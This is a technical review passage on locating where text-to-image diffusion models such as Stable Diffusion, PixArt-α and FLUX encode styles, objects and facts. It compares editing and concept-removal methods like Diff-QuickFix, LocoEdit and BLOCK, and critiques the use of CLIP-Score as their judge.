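Causal tracing on Stable Diffusion tests whether one cross-attention layer is sufficient to restore a style. The experimenters restore that layer while the other 15 still use the corrupted name, and the style usually doesn't return. Self-attention and residual layers can restore it more easily because their recorded activity already includes the image as it looked in the clean run. LocoGen tests whether layers are necessary for a style, which they can be without being sufficient to produce it. It removes the name from two layers, leaves it intact in the other 14, and checks whether the image keeps the style.

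Basu and colleagues distinguish between indirect and direct effects. Causal tracing measures a layer's indirect effect, which is how much restoring its clean activity repairs an image after damage elsewhere. LocoGen measures a layer's direct effect, which is how much the image changes when the experimenter changes the layer's own input. The direct effect is more useful for removing a style, because it shows which layers can make the style disappear when they don't receive its name.

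### Diffusion transformers

Because diffusion transformers differ in how they take in the prompt, Zarei and colleagues wanted a signal that any attention-based model provides. They chose the attention contribution, the size of what a word adds to the image at a given block. For text token $j$ and image patch $i$, it is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{h}_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{out}\Big\|_2 ,$$

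which combines the attention weight, the token's value and the output projection across the block's $H$ heads. A token scores high when the image attends to it strongly and its value vector makes a large difference after projection. The program averages over all patches, combines the tokens of the name, and averages again over prompts and random seeds. This gives one number per block, and the $K$ blocks with the highest numbers are the candidates.

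So far this is only a measurement, since the formula captures how much a word adds but not what it adds. The researchers then intervene, much as in LocoGen. They give the candidate blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert", and check whether Batman disappears. In PixArt-α, they swap the text that enters cross-attention. In FLUX, they run the model once with each prompt and copy the neutral text vectors into the chosen blocks of the Batman run.

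To test this broadly, the researchers built LocK, a dataset covering 1,108 artistic styles, 31 copyrighted characters, 50 kinds of sensitive content, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks and 40 animals, each with dozens of prompts. Nearly nine tenths of the prompts concern style, so the findings on style rest on far more data than the others. For most categories, the researchers use LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether an image shows the intended subject. For style, they use a measure called CSD.

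The three models differ considerably in how they distribute knowledge across their blocks. SANA, which has 10 blocks, concentrates most knowledge in a small group of them. PixArt-α spreads it more widely across 28, though some blocks come up repeatedly. In FLUX, which has 57, withholding a character's name from two blocks noticeably lowers the CLIP-Score. Characters, landmarks and celebrities fade quickly in FLUX as $K$ grows, while animals persist much longer. Zarei and colleagues conclude that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely.

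In PixArt-α, withholding an artist's name from four blocks removed the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve, which is over 40% of the network. LocoGen had controlled Van Gogh's style with just two layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Either the newer architecture spreads his style more widely, or the stricter style measure detects traces that CLIP-Score missed. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

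The researchers also suggest that abstract, simple styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. The examples look plausible, with Patrick Caulfield's flat colours needing fewer blocks than Monet's brushwork, but the evidence is thin. The researchers grouped artists by the number of blocks and asked GPT-4o whether the groups matched the artists' known characteristics. Having someone rate the styles without seeing the groups would have been a better test.

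As a check on the ranking, they compared it with brute force on PixArt-α, trying all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks.

| Method | Drop in CLIP-Score | Drop in CSD | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best window by brute force | 0.0232 | 0.0812 | 28 |
| Attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 | 1 |

The fast method achieves about 85% of the effect with a twenty-eighth of the work, which is a good tradeoff for most purposes. But the six blocks it selected were less effective than the six found by brute force, which it could also have selected. So the blocks where a name adds most to the image are not quite the blocks that matter most for the result. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their method ranks blocks but doesn't determine how many are enough, and that there is no benchmark where the true location is known beforehand.

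### Searches by other groups

The closest test by other researchers concerns words that appear inside the picture, such as "STOP" on a sign. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt as LocoGen does for SD-XL and DeepFloyd. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors change from layer to layer, so they copied keys and values from a second run instead. They found that three of 70 layers were responsible for the words in SD-XL (55 to 57), one of 22 in DeepFloyd and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers hold less than 1% of each model's parameters.

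Their score comes from software that reads text in images, so it doesn't depend on CLIP. They also tested what these layers take from the prompt. When they gave the chosen layers a prompt with a different word and a different scene, the word in the picture changed and the scene stayed. The effect is clearer in some models than in others. The match with the new word rose from 0.24 to 0.45 in DeepFloyd, but only from 0.23 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 3. (Unrelated words score above zero because they share letters.)

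This supports LocoGen's main claim that a few layers can control one kind of content. It also qualifies the result that DeepFloyd has no fixed place for styles or facts. If one layer in DeepFloyd handles written words across many prompts, the model can have a fixed place for some kinds of content.

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) partly supports LocoGen's separation of style from objects in SD-XL. It examines SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SD-XL, with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a block's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a learned list, here of 5,120. The researchers moved patterns from one image into another as the model drew it, and counted which block supplied the useful ones. Changes of style, colour, material and background relied mostly on one block, and changes of objects on a different one. The locations match LocoGen's less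 well, because LocoGen's window for objects begins early, at layer 15, while Surkov and colleagues found most of the useful object patterns in the ascending part. They suggest that an earlier block determines the overall composition, which might be what LocoGen detects.

### From control to storage

LocoGen can only identify cross-attention layers, because it changes the text input to those layers alone. It finds where the network takes in a name. The brushstrokes might come from the same layers, or from later ones that respond to the changes the name caused.

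The gap between where a prompt can change the image and where the model holds the knowledge is widest for facts. If a few layers receive "Joe Biden" and the picture shows Biden, then his name can override the rest of the prompt at those layers. But the fact is the link from "the President of the United States" to a particular person, and the changed prompt already supplies that person's name. The model could hold the link in the text encoder, or anywhere between there and the image.

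In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection and count the default president among the choices a prompt leaves open. They generated images from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled the results with a classifier, and trained a simple probe on each layer's activity to predict the label. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender was easier to predict after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. Pushing the activity of a few self-attention layers along the probe's direction cut the gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087, where 0 is an exact match with the target shares. A rival method that adjusts the UNet's middle block reached 0.046, so self-attention layers aren't the only place to change the choice. LocoGen's map may well be right for things the prompt names but wrong for things the model fills in by itself.

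Other evidence suggests that the location a method identifies may not be where the information is stored. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) studied single training images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 has memorized, and found that different methods pick inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined language models, where causal tracing began, and found essentially no relation between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where an edit succeeds in changing a fact. Edits to early and middle layers worked well even when tracing placed the fact elsewhere. Image models therefore need the same test, comparing an edit at the located layer with the same edit at other layers.

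## Does knowing the place help to change the model?

In the ICLR 2024 paper, Basu and colleagues ran a version of that test with Diff-QuickFix, an editing method they had based on their tracing result. The edit is a single formula, so they could apply it at one layer after another and see where it worked.

### Rewriting one matrix

Causal tracing had pointed to the first self-attention layer of CLIP's text encoder. Diff-QuickFix changes one of that layer's four weight matrices, the output projection. Suppose a model's owner wants R2D2 to come out as an ordinary robot. The owner pairs captions that mention "R2D2" with captions that mention "robot". For pair $i$, $k_i$ is the vector that enters the output projection at the last token of "R2D2", and $v_i$ is what the original projection produces for "robot". The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

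$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|W k_i - v_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|_2^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $W'$ is the original matrix. The first term is small when "R2D2" produces the output of "robot". The second is small when the weights have barely moved, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly, with no training:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_{i} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i} k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

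$I$ is the identity matrix, and $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is the matrix of all products between an entry of $v_i$ and an entry of $k_i$.

An example with single numbers shows what $\lambda$ does. Let $W' = 1$, $k = 1$ and $v = 0$, so the original model outputs 1 and the owner wants 0. The formula reduces to $W = \lambda/(\lambda+1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new weight is 0.5, which achieves only half of the edit. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is about 0.09, which achieves nearly all of the edit but moves the weight almost twice as far from the value that other prompts depend on.

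Those side effects also follow from the formula. With a single pair, the output for any other input $u$ is

$$W u = W'u + \frac{k^{\top}u}{\lambda + \|k\|_2^2}\,(v - W'k).$$

An input at right angles to $k$ gives the same output as before, but the output for an input similar to $k$ also moves towards "robot". So removing R2D2 should not affect wheat fields, but it might affect other droids.

### What the edit achieved

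Basu and colleagues used Diff-QuickFix to remove five artists' styles and five objects, including Snoopy and Nemo, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. An edit takes less than a second, which they report is 1,000 times faster than Concept Ablation and Concept Erasure, two 2023 methods that fine-tune the UNet. The CLIP-Scores after removal were comparable. Removing all ten concepts in one edit worked about as well as removing them one at a time. In a larger test, they removed the styles of 50 artists at once. They also updated five facts, such as the US president, whom the model had drawn as Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden.

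| Text compared with the images | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Artist's name (50 styles removed) | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Outdated fact | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Correct fact | 0.22 | 0.29 |

CLIP gives even a mismatched image and text a score well above zero. In the table, images of the wrong person scored 0.22 against the right answer before the edit, so the score of 0.23 for the outdated fact after the edit is roughly what a mismatch would get.

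When Basu and colleagues removed one of the ten concepts, the scores for the other nine hardly changed. The edit also worked for misspellings of Van Gogh's name and most paraphrases. But the prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no words with "Van Gogh", still produced his style. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. This follows from the formula, since the edit acts only when something like the original phrase passes through the layer. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts are still in the UNet. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) reports that later studies recovered concepts that other methods had erased.

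### Would another layer have done as well?

As a control, Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to each of the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers. The edit worked only in the layer they had identified by causal tracing. In the others, the CLIP-Scores stayed high and the images resembled those of the unedited model.

Many localization studies skip this comparison, and results for language models show why it matters. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested ROME, an editing method that its developers had motivated with causal tracing, by rewriting 652 facts that the language model GPT-J recalled correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default, the edits achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, and at every other layer tested except the last, more than 96%. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised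 this to 94.8%. In further tests that erased facts, strengthened them, or used other editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

According to the GPT-J study, a successful edit at the located layer is weak evidence for the localization, because the same edit might work elsewhere. Basu's control test addresses this possibility. The edit works nearly everywhere in GPT-J but in fewer places in CLIP's text encoder. The GPT-J study also covers only short factual sentences and two language models, so its result may not carry over to images.

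Still, the control test is only a partial reply. The GPT-J researchers asked whether differences in tracing between facts predict differences in editing. Tracing in CLIP's text encoder gave the same layer for every concept, so there are no differences to compare. Tracing and editing agree only in that both peak at the first layer, and the two peaks may have a common cause, since an edit there has the same advantage as a repair. An engineer might also have tried the first layer without causal tracing.

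Tracing was also compared with editing in the UNet, where it was a poor guide. It had marked most cross-attention layers as not causal, and the ICLR paper concluded that the UNet would be hard to edit because its knowledge was so dispersed. The group's next method successfully edits the model by changing only a few cross-attention layers.

### LocoEdit

LocoEdit, from the ICML 2024 paper, uses the layers that LocoGen finds. Basu and colleagues take prompts such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and matching prompts without the artist. They stack the vectors of the last subject tokens as the rows of two matrices, $X_{\text{orig}}$ and $X_{\text{target}}$. For a layer's original key matrix $\hat{W}$, the new one is

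$$W = \big(X_{\text{orig}}^{\top}X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(X_{\text{orig}}^{\top}X_{\text{target}}\hat{W} + \lambda \hat{W}\big).$$

The same edit applies to the value matrix, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 for every model. This is the Diff-QuickFix solution, except that vectors are written as rows instead of columns. After the edit, the layer responds to the end of "Van Gogh" roughly as it used to respond to "painting".

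LocoGen unsurprisingly predicts where this will work, because it tests what happens when certain layers receive a different prompt, and LocoEdit makes nearly the same change permanent. In the GPT-J study, tracing was likewise most informative when the researchers designed the edit to imitate tracing, although even then it explained little. A search that tests nearly the same change as the edit is a better guide to editing than one that measures something else, but for the same reason its success is weaker evidence of where the model stores anything.

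LocoEdit worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. For style, the CLIP-Score fell most on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and less on the other two, while factual updates worked about equally well on all four. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit matched Diff-QuickFix and the two fine-tuning methods for style, did better than Diff-QuickFix for facts, and did slightly worse than the other methods for objects. Basu and colleagues say it did worse for objects because the edit changes some of an object's characteristics instead of replacing the whole object, and they argue that this is enough for a trademark.

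They also tested the models on 320 ordinary prompts, each putting a common object in one of four places. The unedited model scored 30.04, on a scale 100 times that of the scores above. After a style edit, LocoEdit's model scored 29.99 and Diff-QuickFix's scored 29.61. After an object edit, the scores were 29.40 for LocoEdit and 29.32 for Diff-QuickFix. Neither method does much general damage by this measure.

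LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, and the edited model produced pictures that made no sense. LocoGen had removed styles from DeepFloyd by temporarily changing the prompt, so the location was right and the edit was at fault. LocoEdit rewrites only the response to the last subject token, but with DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, later tokens also carry information about Van Gogh. Basu and colleagues suspect that rewriting the response to every token would destroy too much else.

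It is less clear whether LocoEdit needs LocoGen at all. TIME, an earlier closed-form editor, changes the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer without searching first. Basu and colleagues say that editing only the located layers is better than editing all of them, but their evidence is one set of example pictures, without scores. In some of the object and fact examples, editing every layer gave the wrong output. The set doesn't include style, although style is the paper's main use. Basu and colleagues also don't report the same edit on an equal number of other cross-attention layers, which would be the counterpart of the control test in the text encoder.

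### Switching off neurons

Basu and colleagues tried to trace style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to individual neurons within the layers that LocoGen had found. They computed the key and value vectors for prompts with and without an artist's name. For each neuron (one coordinate of these vectors), they calculated a z-score, which measures how strongly its activity differs between the two sets of prompts. They then switched off the neurons with the largest differences during image generation.

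Switching off 50 of the 1,280 neurons weakened the styles of artists such as Monet and Picasso, and switching off 100 weakened them more. Image quality fell as more neurons were switched off. Basu and colleagues suggest that these neurons also carry information about other things, much as single features did in FALCON.

This makes the result hard to interpret, because a damaged picture also looks less like a Monet, and the paper has no comparison with 100 randomly chosen neurons. The test prompts were also among those used to choose the neurons, so the experiment gives little evidence about new prompts. It shows that changing a small share of neurons can suppress a style, but not that those neurons are specific to that style.

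### Training only some of the blocks

For diffusion transformers, Zarei and colleagues went back to fine-tuning and used localization to decide which blocks to train. They ranked the 28 blocks of PixArt-α by attention contribution.

Their first application was personalization with DreamBooth, a method that ties a new subject to an identifier in the prompt. To teach the model someone's dog, they looked up the blocks most important for "dog" and trained only the top nine. On every measure they used, this worked better than training all 28 blocks. The model followed prompts such as a request for the dog "in origami style" more closely and was less likely to spoil its images of other breeds, such as huskies and golden retrievers.

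The second application was removing concepts, following Concept Ablation. They generate an image from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a character running", add noise to it, and train the model to remove that noise when the prompt is "a photo of the Batman running". Eventually, the model responds to "the Batman" as it would to "a character". They did the same for each of the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduces best, training only five blocks.

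Removal was about as effective as with training the whole network, and the model kept more of its ability to generate related content. Overall image quality also stayed higher, as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Training was 15 to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

These gains are useful, but they may have little to do with localization. Training any five blocks instead of all 28 saves memory and limits the damage to everything else the model generates. Zarei and colleagues compare their method only with training all the blocks. If five randomly chosen blocks removed the styles just as well, the ranking would have contributed nothing.

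### CLIP as the judge

LocoGen selects the layers that give the lowest CLIP-Score for style and objects, and Basu and colleagues then use CLIP-Score to grade the edits to those layers. If the score can fall without the style or object being successfully removed, LocoGen will favour layers where this happens, and the edits to them will be wrongly graded as successful.

DeepFloyd shows how CLIP-Score could mislead. A picture that makes no sense probably doesn't look much like a Van Gogh, so a low score could have counted the broken model as a success. The failure became clear only from looking at the pictures. Human ratings would have been a good safeguard, but the raters in the ICML 2024 paper judged LocoGen's temporary prompt changes, not the edited models.

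Updating facts is a harder test, because the score for the new person has to rise, and a ruined picture can't raise it. The results for the US president and similar facts are therefore better evidence that the edit works than any of the results for style.

Zarei and colleagues use the style measure CSD to locate styles, but they grade removal with CLIP, following the Concept Ablation protocol. One of their measures counts a removal as successful if CLIP rates the image as closer to "a painting" than to "Van Gogh style", so an image with a faint but recognisable Van Gogh style might pass.

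Staniszewski and colleagues provide outside evidence that knowing the location helps, from a task that depends less on CLIP. They changed the text in a picture using the few layers that control written words. On SD-XL, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3, this was faster than prompt-to-prompt editing, an established method, and it produced the new word more accurately and kept more of the original picture. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so it supports locating as an aid to changing one picture rather than the whole model.

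### Rival editors

Two more closed-form editors appeared at about the same time as Diff-QuickFix. Unified Concept Editing changes cross-attention layers and can remove several concepts at once, while ReFACT makes a small change to CLIP's text encoder. Kim and Qi give one general formula for all such editors, including TIME. It solves for weights that produce the same output for the unwanted concept as the old weights produced for its replacement. The Maryland editors therefore use common mathematics, and their main contribution is a claim about where to apply it.

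In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) compare removal methods and criticize the closed-form family as a whole, including the Maryland group's work. They describe these methods as widely applicable and say they need little compute. But weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones harm the images, which is the trade-off that $\lambda$ controls. Damage also builds up when an owner removes concepts one after another. Basu's removal of 50 styles doesn't show otherwise, because it solved for all 50 in one calculation, whereas artists' requests would arrive over months. An owner who kept the original weights could avoid some of the damage by solving for the full list again after each request.

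Kumar and colleagues propose a method, BLOCK, for newer models such as FLUX. It replaces the narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network with a transcoder, a small network trained to give the same output with only a few units active at a time. The model's owner can then disable the units that respond to an unwanted concept. On FLUX, BLOCK's accuracy at removing styles was up to 21 percentage points higher than that of the methods they compared it with. BLOCK also depends on acting in the right place, but it doesn't have to search for that place as LocoGen does, because the architecture sends the prompt's information through the layer BLOCK replaces.
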